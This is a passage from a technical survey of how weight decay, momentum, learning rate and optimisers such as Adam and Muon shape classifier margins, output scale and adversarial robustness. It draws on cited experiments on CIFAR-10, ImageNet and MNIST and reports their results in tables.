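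Since we^w is roughly 1/λ, dividing λ by ten raises the gap by only about 2. The gap would reach 16.6, where a 32-bit softmax collapses, only if λ were about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The balance also keeps the gradient of the loss with respect to the input from vanishing. For an example at distance 1 from the boundary, the norm of this gradient settles at λw², or 0.017 for λ = 0.0005, so a PGD attack still has a direction to follow.

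The final slope still depends on the data. At λ = 0.0005, moving the example from distance 1 to distance 0.1 lowers the gap at the balance point to 2.1 but raises the output's slope from 5.8 to 21.

A homogeneous network of degree L has a similar balance. Full-batch training can come to rest only where the gradient of the average loss equals −λθ. Taking the dot product of both sides with θ and applying Euler's identity, ∇q·θ = Lq, gives for two classes

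λρ² = L × average of q/(1 + e^q)

where ρ is the weight norm and q is an example's logit gap. The quantity q/(1 + e^q) never exceeds 0.28, so the squared weight norm at rest is at most 0.28L/λ, whatever the data.

The smallest two-layer network, with output ab, balances where 1/(1 + e^(ab)) = λ. For the three values of λ in the table, its gaps are 5.3, 7.6 and 9.9. These are larger than with one weight because the penalty on a² + b² rises only in proportion to ab, whereas the penalty on a single weight rises with its square. For an input feature of size x, the output is abx and a nonzero balance exists only when x is greater than 2λ, so weight decay can remove a very weak feature completely.

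Weight decay can stop this growth and still let a network reach zero training error. D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, using the same number of steps for every subset. On the smaller subsets, the network still reached zero training error with weight decay, and its test error was lower than without it.

### How the strength of decay changes the direction

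At a resting point, the weights satisfy

θ = (1/λ) × average of ∇q/(1 + e^q)

At a stationary point of the loss with weight decay, the weights are a weighted sum of the gradients of the examples' gaps, with coefficients that fall as the gaps grow. When the decay coefficient λ is small, the gaps are large and the examples with the smallest gaps dominate the sum. The stationarity condition then approaches the KKT condition for the largest normalised margin. Weak decay therefore favours a large margin, although the regularisation path reaches the largest one only as λ goes to zero.

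Strong decay favours a different boundary because it keeps the weights so small that every logit gap is close to zero, which gives all the examples nearly equal coefficients. In a linear classifier with two equally large classes, w then points along the difference between the class means. This direction maximises the average signed distance from the boundary, whereas the SVM direction maximises the smallest distance.

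In the earlier example with points (1, 0) and (0, 3), the boundary is 0.89 from the first point and 1.36 from the second when λ = 0.01. When λ = 1, the distances are 0.71 and 2.11. Stronger decay raises the average distance but moves the boundary closer to the first point, which was already the nearer one. In the limit of very strong decay, that point is only 0.32 from the boundary.

### Layers followed by normalisation

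Weight decay cannot directly limit the output scale of a scale-invariant layer, because shrinking the weights doesn't change the function. *Weight Rescaling* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) describes how a batch-normalised layer standardises each unit's output, multiplies the result by a trainable gain and adds a trainable shift. The gain, not the weight norm, sets the size of the output. The final layer, which usually has no normalisation after it, also affects the size of the logits.

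The network ab is a simple model of this arrangement, with a as a gain and b as a last-layer weight. If decay acts on both, the logit gap settles at the values given above. If it acts only on b, a keeps growing while b shrinks, and their product eventually grows like half of log t. A training recipe that exempts the gains from weight decay can therefore let the output scale grow without limit, even if it decays every other weight.

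Weight decay still matters in the normalised layers because it affects how fast their weights change direction. Weights with a smaller norm have larger gradients and turn further with each step, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the weight norm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tracked this rate in the first layer of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 (*Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, 2018). It fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without decay, as the weights grew, but stayed roughly constant between scheduled learning rate cuts when decay was used.

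They also tested which layers were responsible for the gain in accuracy. Decaying only the last layer made little difference, whereas decaying the convolutional layers, all followed by batch normalisation, produced most of the gain. In another run, they turned decay off and rescaled every normalised layer after each epoch to its norm in the run with decay. This rescaling affects only later updates, yet it closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest.

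Weight decay changes the labels these networks assign to test images, but mostly by altering the course of training rather than by limiting the outputs. The experiment doesn't show whether the decision boundary moved towards the images or away from them.

Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that the shrinkage isn't essential. They replaced weight decay with a rule that periodically rescales the weights to norm 1. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 trained this way reached 92.84% accuracy, compared with 92.49% for the best weight decay they tried, and a ResNet-18 reached 94.88%, compared with 94.51%. Keeping weight decay on for all 200 epochs could also lead to overfitting after epoch 60, which did not happen when they switched it off at that point. They attribute the overfitting to gradients that keep growing relative to the weights.

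### Gradient noise and the weight Jacobian

D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps the examples' gradients from vanishing after interpolation, which preserves the noise from choosing random batches. This explanation does not depend on normalisation. In the one-weight model, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output has size λw at the balance instead of falling to zero.

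They conjecture that the remaining noise makes training behave, on average, as if it were minimising

loss + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ησ²‖J_θ‖²

Here σ is the typical size of the loss's derivative with respect to the outputs. J_θ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, not the inputs, and its squared norm is averaged over the training set. Under this conjecture, weight decay keeps σ above zero, and the noise then pushes the weights toward values at which the outputs are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

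To test the conjecture, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with many combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ. They measured J_θ on a running average of the weights, which removes much of the noise. The norm of J_θ fell steadily as ηλ increased. Test error was lowest near ηλ = 0.005 and rose on either side, so regularizing J_θ more strongly eventually reduced accuracy.

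Another comparison shows that weight decay does more than penalise the norm. D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to 0.001 in all of them. The networks reached the same training loss and weight norm but had different test errors. The difference must therefore come from the direction of the weights, which depended on the earlier, noisier training.

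However, the conjecture has weaknesses. It assumes that the loss derivative has about the same size on every example, but late in training without decay, a few examples with small gaps dominate the gradient. D'Angelo and colleagues checked this approximation only while the learning rate was large. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, the relation between learning rate and J_θ also reversed when they lowered the learning rate at the end instead of averaging the weights. They suggest that removing decay and lowering the rate changed the noise, which in turn changed the solution that training approached.

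By the first-layer inequality, a small J_θ and modest first-layer weights imply small input gradients at the training examples. But shrinking the outputs also lowers J_θ, so a lower J_θ does not show that the decision boundary has moved.

### Measured changes in the input Jacobian

Zhang and colleagues measured the input Jacobian itself at the end of training. They also used K-FAC, an optimiser that multiplies the gradient by the inverse of an approximate curvature matrix. These are the squared Frobenius norms:

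| Optimiser and network | No weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, VGG-16 | 564 | 142 |
| SGD, ResNet-32 | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| K-FAC, VGG-16 | 498 | 51 |
| K-FAC, ResNet-32 | 2,115 | 64 |

Taking square roots, decay divided the norm by 2.0 and 1.6 under SGD, and by 3.1 and 5.7 under K-FAC. The larger effect under K-FAC has a mathematical explanation. Decay combined with this optimiser acts approximately like a penalty on θᵀGθ, where G is the average of J_θᵀJ_θ. In a homogeneous network of degree L, Euler's identity gives J_θθ = Lf, where f is the vector of logits, so

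θᵀGθ = L² × average of ‖f‖²

The penalty applies to the size of the logits. In a linear network whose inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, the average of ‖f‖² equals the squared norm of the input Jacobian. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for K-FAC's approximation to G, with L in place of L².

On CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, decay raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points for the VGG-16 and 1.2 for the ResNet-32 under SGD, and by 6.0 and 5.4 under K-FAC. To produce these gains, decay must have changed some predicted labels, which rescaling the outputs alone cannot do. But the Jacobian norms do not show how much of their decline came from smaller outputs, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure the distance to the decision boundary.

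Their third mechanism concerns K-FAC in networks with batch normalisation. Practical versions add a constant to the curvature matrix for stability. As the weights of a normalised layer grow, their curvature shrinks and the constant dominates, so K-FAC starts to behave like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

### An early comparison with adversarial training

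In a linear classifier, robustness to a given attack depends only on the boundary, so the effect of decay is easier to isolate. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) uses logistic regression to distinguish threes from sevens in MNIST. If m is an example's signed distance from the boundary, the ordinary loss is log(1 + e^(−‖w‖m)). Weight decay limits ‖w‖, the factor that multiplies the distance. Adversarial training with changes of length ε replaces m with m − ε, which shifts the data towards the boundary. If every example is still correctly classified after the shift, a larger ‖w‖ still lowers the loss, so adversarial training alone need not stop the outputs from growing.

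Galloway and colleagues attacked the classifiers by moving every pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a classifier with 1.6% error on clean images had 99% error under this attack. A classifier trained from random weights with weight decay had about 4% error on clean images and 64% under attack. Multiplying w by a constant cannot change either error rate, so the boundary must have moved, which also raised the error on clean images.

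Galloway and colleagues report that training with weight decay from random weights leads to approximately the direction of the average three minus the average seven, which fits the analysis of strong decay. They also started a classifier from that difference, which reduced the error under attack by 39 percentage points before any training with decay. Their headline improvement of 40 points came from a classifier that started there, so the run from random weights is a cleaner test of weight decay.

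Adversarial training did better than weight decay against the attack used in training, with about 29% error, and had about 4% error on clean images. But it left the classifier more vulnerable than weight decay did to an attack that changes only a few pixels.

The same researchers trained a four-layer convolutional network without normalisation on CIFAR-10. Weight decay of 0.001 raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points for most changes smaller than 16/255 per pixel. For larger changes the network without decay did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%. Vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation for the gain, because larger logits would tend to weaken PGD and make the network without decay look more robust. Some of the gain may reflect higher accuracy on unaltered images. Decay also set some first-layer filters to exactly zero, much as it removes a weak feature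 in the two-weight model.

### Stability of the input gradient

Researchers often use the input gradient to explain which pixels a classifier relied on. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, tested how stable such explanations are when noise is added to the image. They trained a convolutional network without normalisation layers on CIFAR-10 at five levels of decay. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range and compared the gradient maps before and after:

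| Weight decay λ | Test accuracy | Weight norm | Correlation between gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.8% | 30.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.00005 | 86.4% | 23.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.0005 | 88.6% | 11.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | 86.1% | 4.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 81.4% | 3.6 | 0.64 |

Multiplying the logits by a constant multiplies both gradient maps by the same constant and leaves their correlation unchanged. The increase in correlation from 0.32 to 0.62 therefore shows that decay changed the shape of the function, and it did so without reducing accuracy. The final increase in decay reduced accuracy by almost five percentage points and made the maps barely more stable.

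Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect through the function's second derivatives with respect to the input, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. They prove an upper bound on these derivatives that decreases with the layers' weight norms. But shrinking the outputs also lowers the second derivatives, and it does not stabilise the pattern in the map.

One of their networks with a smooth activation function, trained with weight decay of 0.005, had a second-derivative norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Another such network, trained without decay but with a direct penalty on second derivatives, had a norm of 8.5 and a correlation of 0.84. Their accuracies were similar, at 86.1% and 85.6%, but the more stable network had weights more than four times as large. A stable gradient therefore does not require small weights, and part of the decline under decay probably came from smaller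 outputs.

Like large linear regions, a stable gradient does not guarantee a distant boundary.

### Weight decay in adversarial training

AutoAttack provides better evidence about the boundary, since some of its attacks do not depend on output scale. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used it to test wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under attack from 46.4% to 52.2%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 85.9% to 86.1%. In a network twice as wide, accuracy under attack rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. Plots of the predicted labels around an image also showed a larger region of correct predictions with more decay, a change that rescaling the logits could not produce.

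Part of the benefit came from less overfitting. With weaker decay, the networks learned faster at first, but their robustness on new images began to decline earlier. Pang and colleagues therefore compared the best checkpoint of each run. When they also lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, the network with decay of 0.0005 was still the most robust. The gains were smaller in two faster forms of adversarial training, where raising decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points.

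Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, adjust the decay at every step so that its pull remains a fixed fraction c of the gradient's size:

λₜ = c ‖∇loss‖ / ‖w‖

They compared this rule with the best fixed decay they could find for adversarial training on each of six data sets:

| Data set | AutoAttack accuracy, fixed / adaptive | Clean accuracy, fixed / adaptive | Weight norm, fixed / adaptive |
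|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.2% / 50.0% | 84.3% / 87.1% | 35.6 / 7.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.5% / 27.2% | 60.2% / 61.4% | 51.3 / 13.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16.7% / 19.7% | 47.9% / 48.5% | 25.6 / 15.0 |
| SVHN | 44.2% / 47.1% | 92.0% / 93.0% | 102.1 / 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.7% / 79.2% | 84.0% / 85.4% | 14.4 / 9.1 |
| Flowers | 32.4% / 39.2% | 91.0% / 90.4% | 19.9 / 13.9 |

Robustness rose on all six datasets, and clean accuracy fell only on Flowers, by 0.6 percentage points. The decision boundary evidently moved out of the attack's range for more test images. The lower weight norms are much less informative, because these networks contain normalisation layers. The fixed-decay baseline on CIFAR-10 also looks weak compared with the 52.2% that Pang and colleagues obtained with fixed decay, although they used a deeper network and a different learning-rate schedule.

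The adaptive rule would not stop the outputs from growing in the one-weight model. Its decay term is always c times the size of the loss gradient, so w still grows like log((1 − c)t). The best values of c in these experiments were between 0.014 and 0.067, which would barely slow that growth. In adversarial training, many attacked examples remain hard to classify, so the batch gradients stay large and the decay stays strong.

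The benefit may not carry over to larger data sets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), changing weight decay around its default value had no effect on robustness. That study used modern convolutional networks and vision transformers, often with pretrained weights and heavy data augmentation. Augmentation makes the training set harder to fit, so there may have been less overfitting for weight decay to prevent than on CIFAR-10.

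## What momentum, learning rate and the choice of optimiser do

An optimiser can change how fast the outputs grow, how fast the weights turn, and the direction the weights turn towards. For a linear classifier on separable data, adding momentum or changing the learning rate affects only the speed, as long as the learning rate stays small enough. Switching from gradient descent to Adam or Muon can change the limiting direction, and therefore the decision boundary that training approaches.

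### Momentum and the maximum-margin direction

Momentum follows old gradients as well as the current one, so it could in principle lead to a different classifier. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, prove that it does not for linear classifiers. Their update averages past gradients:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η mₜ

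The theorem requires linearly separable data and a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. The momentum coefficient β and learning rate η must be constant, with η below the same limit as for plain gradient descent. Under these conditions, for almost every data set and any starting point, w(t) − ŵ log t stays bounded, where ŵ is the SVM solution. The weights therefore converge in direction to ŵ, as Soudry and colleagues found without momentum.

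The proof treats the weights rather like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The loss can rise for a while, because the weights keep moving after the gradient has changed, but the following sum never rises:

loss + (1 − β)/(2βη) × ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖²

The sum acts as an energy that decreases at every step, so the squared step lengths have a finite total. Wang and colleagues deduce that the weights under momentum stay within a bounded distance of ŵ log t, so momentum doesn't change their limiting direction.

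With random batches the limit is the same, but the conditions are stricter. The slope of the loss must change at a bounded rate everywhere, which is true of the logistic loss but not the exponential loss. The largest permitted learning rate also shrinks to zero as β approaches 1.

### The longer effective step

Wang and colleagues show that with momentum in this averaged form, convergence late in training goes like C/(ηt), where C does not depend on β, so momentum does not change its speed. PyTorch's *SGD* leaves out the factor 1 − β, so momentum multiplies the effective learning rate by 1/(1 − β). Whether momentum accelerates late training therefore depends partly on how the software defines it.

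In the one-weight model with η = 0.1, the logit gap after 10,000 steps is about 6.9 without momentum and 9.2 with PyTorch's momentum at β = 0.9. Without momentum, the model needs 100,000 steps to reach 9.2. Late in training, increasing η tenfold has the same effect as adding this momentum. Two networks compared after the same number of epochs may therefore be at different stages of scale growth, even if they are converging to the same decision boundary.

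The boundary differs much less. In the earlier example with points (1, 0) and (0, 3), going from t = 10⁴ to t = 10⁵ makes the output 24% steeper but increases the distance from the boundary to the nearest point by only 0.6%. Someone comparing input Jacobians at equal epochs could easily mistake a difference in training speed for a difference in the solution. Comparing the networks at equal training loss, or keeping η/(1 − β) fixed, removes most of the problem in this example.

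The effective learning rate is a good guide only when the gradient changes little over about 1/(1 − β) steps. At β = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the weight in a one-weight model that starts at zero builds up speed while the gradient is large and keeps growing after the gradient shrinks. The model reaches a gap of about 38 within 500 steps, whereas the logarithmic law predicts only 11.5 even after 10,000. Using a single training example exaggerates the effect, since no other example pulls the weight back, but the result shows that strong momentum can make a network's scale grow rapidly just after it fits its data.

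### A momentum scheme built for margin growth

Ordinary momentum leaves the margin's slow convergence in place, because the gradient that it accumulates still shrinks exponentially as the logit gap grows. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021), in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, divide the gradient by the loss. Writing hₜ for this normalised gradient, their update is

sₜ = t/(t + 1) × (sₜ₋₁ + hₜ)

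wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (sₜ + hₜ)

The coefficient t/(t + 1) approaches 1, so the method forgets less and less and its steps get longer. These are the rates at which the margin approaches its maximum for a linear classifier:

| Method | Shortfall in the margin after t steps |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about 1/log t |
| Normalised gradient descent | about 1/t |
| Ji and colleagues' momentum scheme | about (log t)/t² |

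The scheme comes from restating the margin problem. With the exponential loss, −hₜ is a weighted average of the label-adjusted examples, and the examples with the smallest gaps get the largest weights. The shortest such average points in the maximum-margin direction, and its length is the maximum margin. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 3), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the shortest average, (0.9, 0.3). Its length is 0.949, which matches the limit found earlier. Ji and colleagues use Nesterov's accelerated method, a standard way of speeding up convex optimisation, to find the shortest average, and then translate the result back into steps for w.

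For 1,000 examples of length at most 1 and a best margin of 0.1, their bound guarantees a margin of at least 0.095 after 1,000 steps. By then the weight norm is at least 25,000 and every logit gap exceeds 2,300. The direction converges quickly because the weight norm grows like t² instead of log t. Lyu and Li used the same principle when they raised the learning rate as the loss fell. The guarantee applies only to linear classifiers, and it does not cover the usual momentum routine with constant β and an unnormalised gradient.

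### Other norms lead to other margins

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Measuring the step's length in another norm gives a different algorithm. Limiting the largest change in any one weight gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Limiting the sum of the absolute changes gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient.

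*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in the limit of very small steps, each of these methods increases its own margin in a homogeneous network. The normalised and smoothed margins are defined as before, but with the weight norm that defines the algorithm.

The proof resembles Lyu and Li's. If u is the speed of the weights in the chosen norm, the summed loss E falls at the rate u², and the weight norm grows at a rate of at most u. Homogeneity and the definition of the step give L E log(1/E) ≤ ‖θ‖u, so the smoothed margin cannot fall. The argument requires the margin to be measured in the same norm that limits the step. It applies once E is below 1, and it covers ReLU networks without biases. Tsilivis and colleagues also show that every limiting direction is a KKT point of the matching margin problem.

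A larger margin of this kind improved test accuracy only slightly in their experiments. They trained networks to imitate a sparse "teacher" network, a task that suits coordinate descent. Switching from gradient descent to coordinate descent as soon as training accuracy reached 100% helped only marginally, far less than using coordinate descent from the start. Most of coordinate descent's benefit evidently came from training before interpolation.

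### Which input changes each margin resists

For a linear classifier, each margin is a distance from the data to the boundary, but the norm used for the weights can differ from the norm used for the input. If distance is measured by the total absolute change to the input, the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. The distance is then w·x divided by that absolute weight, which is the margin that sign descent maximises. If distance is measured by the largest change to any coordinate, the smallest change alters every coordinate by the same absolute amount, and the distance is w·x divided by the sum of the absolute weights.

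Training on the single example (1, 2) from zero weights gives three different classifiers:

| Algorithm | Classifier, up to scale | Distance by total change | Euclidean distance | Distance by largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Sign descent protects best against changes concentrated in a few pixels, and coordinate descent protects best against small changes to every pixel, such as those in an attack limited to 8/255 per pixel. Most papers call sign descent's margin the ℓ∞ margin, after the norm of the weights, but Tsilivis and colleagues call it the ℓ1 margin, after the norm of the input change.

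Muon's margin uses the spectral norm of the weight matrix. If the classifier has one output, the matrix has a single row and its spectral norm equals its Euclidean norm, so the margin is the usual Euclidean one. With several classes, an input change of Euclidean length r changes the difference between two logits by at most √2 r times the spectral norm. The spectral margin therefore gives a lower bound on the Euclidean distance to the decision boundary.

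As with the Euclidean margin, none of these equalities need hold in a deep network.

### Why analyses of Adam disagree

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. When the gradient changes slowly, the two are about equal in magnitude, so their ratio is close to +1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that full-batch Adam reaches the same maximum margin as sign descent on linearly separable data. Their proof assumes that the learning rate decays and that the averaging coefficient for the gradient is no larger than the one for its size, which is true of Adam's default coefficients.

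The margin converges much faster under Adam than under gradient descent because Adam's steps do not shrink with the gradient. If the learning rate falls like t^(−a), the upper bound on the shortfall in the margin is of order t^(−a/2) for a below 2/3 and t^(−(1−a)) for a between 2/3 and 1. The best choice is near a = 2/3, where halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many steps, while gradient descent would need to square the number of steps. At a = 1, Adam's bound is no better than 1/log t.

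Wang and colleagues had proved that full-batch Adam reaches the Euclidean margin instead. The theorems do not conflict, because Wang and colleagues keep the small constant ε in Adam's denominator, while Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. Once the gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator, the denominator is practically constant, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate.

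Which margin Adam increases depends on how long training lasts. Tsilivis and colleagues trained two-layer networks to distinguish two MNIST digits. Just after reaching 100% training accuracy, Adam with its default ε of 10⁻⁸ increased the margin associated with sign descent. Later that margin fell, and the Euclidean margin slowly began to rise. This happened only once the loss was below 10⁻⁷, which a typical run would not reach. The analysis without ε therefore describes ordinary training better, although the analysis with ε gives the correct limit for Adam as implemented in standard software.

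Adam's behaviour also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) studies Adam with one example per step. The denominator then averages the squares of the individual gradients, which can differ greatly from the square of the average gradient. One data set in the paper is (1, 1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2, −2), (3, 3, −3, −3) and (4, −4, 4, −4), all with label +1. Within each example, all coordinates have the same absolute value, so the denominator is the same for every weight and Adam no longer adapts to individual coordinates.

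Baek and colleagues prove that, on data of this kind, Adam with one example per step converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. Here that direction is (19, 13, 11, 5), whereas every classifier with the largest sign-descent margin gives the first two coordinates equal weight. On other data, Adam's limit can differ from both the Euclidean and the sign-descent solutions. For averaging coefficients close to 1, they characterise it as the maximum margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which uses only the signs of the momentum, keeps sign descent's margin at any batch size if its momentum coefficient is close enough to 1. Unlike Adam, plain SGD has the same limit as its full-batch version, gradient descent.

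### Adam and Muon in homogeneous networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends these results beyond linear classifiers. The limiting directions are KKT points of the following margin problems:

| Optimiser | Weight norm in the margin |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | Euclidean norm |
| Signum, and Adam without ε | Largest absolute weight |
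| Muon on every layer | Largest spectral norm of any layer |

The theorems assume that the network is differentiable in its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. They also assume, without proof, that the weights converge in direction and that the limiting direction has a positive margin. The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the network's degree, but its sum over time must be infinite. For a network of degree 2, the learning rate must fall faster than 1/√t, which rules out a constant rate.

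The learning-rate condition keeps momentum pointing in the direction of the current gradient. For an optimiser with normalised steps, the weight norm is at most about the sum of the learning rates so far, and a logit gap changes at a rate of up to η times the (L − 1)-th power of that norm. If η decays exactly like t^(1/L − 1), the two factors cancel and the gap can keep changing at a constant rate. If η decays faster, the rate goes to zero, and the exponentially small gradient then stays nearly constant over the steps that momentum averages over.

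The paper tests the theory on two-layer networks that classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. Training continued until the loss reached 10⁻⁸, with ε set to a negligible 10⁻²⁰. With both ordinary and squared ReLU units, each optimiser achieved the largest margin in its own norm, except that Signum reached a larger margin than Adam in the norm they share. Momentum did not change which margin gradient descent favoured. The direction also seemed to settle, since its cosine similarity to the final direction stayed above 0.99 for the second half of training.

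People who use Muon often train the weight matrices with it and the remaining parameters with Adam. The combined method maximises a margin whose norm includes the ratio of the two learning rates, so the learning rates affect the limit of training as well as its speed. Raising Muon's learning rate relative to Adam's lets the matrices grow larger compared with the other parameters.

### Robustness across training settings

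These theorems provide little information about how ordinary training settings affect robustness in image classifiers. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD, varying four settings one at a time. The learning rate ranged from 0.0001 to 0.4 (default 0.1), weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01 (default 0.0005), momentum from 0.8 to 0.99 (default 0.9) and batch size from 32 to 2,048 (default 128). Training lasted up to 200 epochs, with early stopping, a cosine schedule and 20% of the training data held out for validation.

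For each setting they measured accuracy on 1,000 test images under changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. Query-based changes come from testing up to 500 altered inputs on the network itself. Transferred changes come from ten other networks, trained with default settings. Zimmer and Karame also tested ensembles, which average the logits of several networks. The results below are for a single network and for an ensemble of three networks trained on separate parts of the data, averaged over three runs:

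| Setting | Single: unaltered | Single: queries | Single: transferred | Ensemble: unaltered | Ensemble: queries | Ensemble: transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 48% | 75% | 20% | 62% |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 89% | 20% | 31% | 83% | 32% | 66% |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 93% | 22% | 1% | 90% | 36% | 30% |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 95% | 26% | 0% | 92% | 48% | 7% |
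| Learning rate 0.4 | 93% | 26% | 0% | 92% | 44% | 2% |
| Weight decay 0.000001 | 88% | 27% | 16% | 82% | 35% | 64% |
| Weight decay 0.0001 | 94% | 32% | 1% | 89% | 41% | 53% |
| Weight decay 0.0005 | 95% | 28% | 0% | 92% | 46% | 6% |
| Weight decay 0.002 | 93% | 33% | 0% | 92% | 45% | 1% |
| Weight decay 0.01 | 79% | 16% | 11% | 86% | 32% | 7% |
| Momentum 0.8 | 95% | 28% | 0% | 91% | 44% | 24% |
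| Momentum 0.9 | 95% | 29% | 0% | 92% | 45% | 7% |
| Momentum 0.95 | 94% | 28% | 0% | 92% | 44% | 1% |
| Momentum 0.99 | 84% | 17% | 4% | 88% | 32% | 4% |
| Batch size 32 | 94% | 36% | 0% | 93% | 48% | 1% |
| Batch size 128 | 95% | 34% | 0% | 92% | 48% | 5% |
| Batch size 512 | 94% | 33% | 2% | 89% | 41% | 51% |
| Batch size 2,048 | 91% | 28% | 27% | 79% | 34% | 66% |

Higher learning rates clearly improved robustness to query attacks and reduced robustness to transferred attacks. Higher weight decay tended to do the same in the ensemble, up to a point. In the single network, its effect on query robustness was irregular, with a peak of 34% at a decay of 0.00008 and a sharp fall at the highest values. The default configuration appears once in each group of rows, and the single network's query accuracy with it was 26%, 28%, 29% and 34%, so differences of a few percentage points between settings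 mean little.

Varying momentum between 0.8 and 0.95 had almost no effect on query robustness. Zimmer and Karame describe the fall at 0.99 as slight, which fits some of the larger ensembles, but the single network's query accuracy dropped from 29% to 17%, and its accuracy on unaltered images dropped by 11 points. Their update uses the summed form of momentum, so moving β from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the effective learning rate only fourfold, from 0.5 to 2, while the learning-rate experiment covers a 4,000-fold range. Learning rates between 0.04 and 0.2 give a similar range of effective rates, and there too the single network's query accuracy changed little, staying between 26% and 29%. Momentum may have had little effect mostly because the range tested was narrow.

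The learning-rate pattern also appeared on ImageNet. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under query-based attacks from 12% to 34% and lowered it under transferred attacks from 20% to 11%. But accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 47% to 69%, so part of the gain under query-based attacks came from a better classifier.

Resistance to transferred changes is poor evidence of a distant boundary. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the single CIFAR-10 network kept 48% accuracy under transferred changes but only 13% under queries. So for many images, a change within the permitted size did cross the boundary, but the changes transferred from other networks did not. Zimmer and Karame found that the input gradients of the loss for networks trained at low learning rates were nearly orthogonal to those for a network trained at the default rate, which would explain why the transferred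 changes failed. Accuracy under queries is a better indicator of boundary distance, but it depends on the limit of 500 queries, and a longer search could only lower it.

To explain the results under queries, Zimmer and Karame argue that high learning rates lead to flatter minima and hence to functions that are smoother in the input. On 100 images, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input was larger at lower learning rates. But this curvature also depends on output scale, so networks trained at a low rate may just have had smaller logit gaps. In the straight-boundary example from the beginning, raising the scale from 1 to 10 reduces the curvature 43-fold at a point at distance 1, without moving the boundary. The link from weights to inputs is also too weak to support the argument. The first-layer inequality gives only an upper bound, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why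 Does Little Robustness Help?*, found that smoothness in the weights had only a marginal and unstable effect on smoothness in the inputs.

Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for networks that resist both query-based and transferred changes to images. Their best single network used a learning rate of 0.13, weight decay of 0.00002, momentum of 0.87 and batches of 1,024. It kept 30% accuracy under query-based changes and 51% under transferred changes, with 87% on unaltered images. With early stopping, training lasted 41 epochs on average under their recommended settings, compared with 186 under the defaults. Because training length varied with the settings, the experiment does not separate robustness gained while fitting the data from changes in robustness afterwards.
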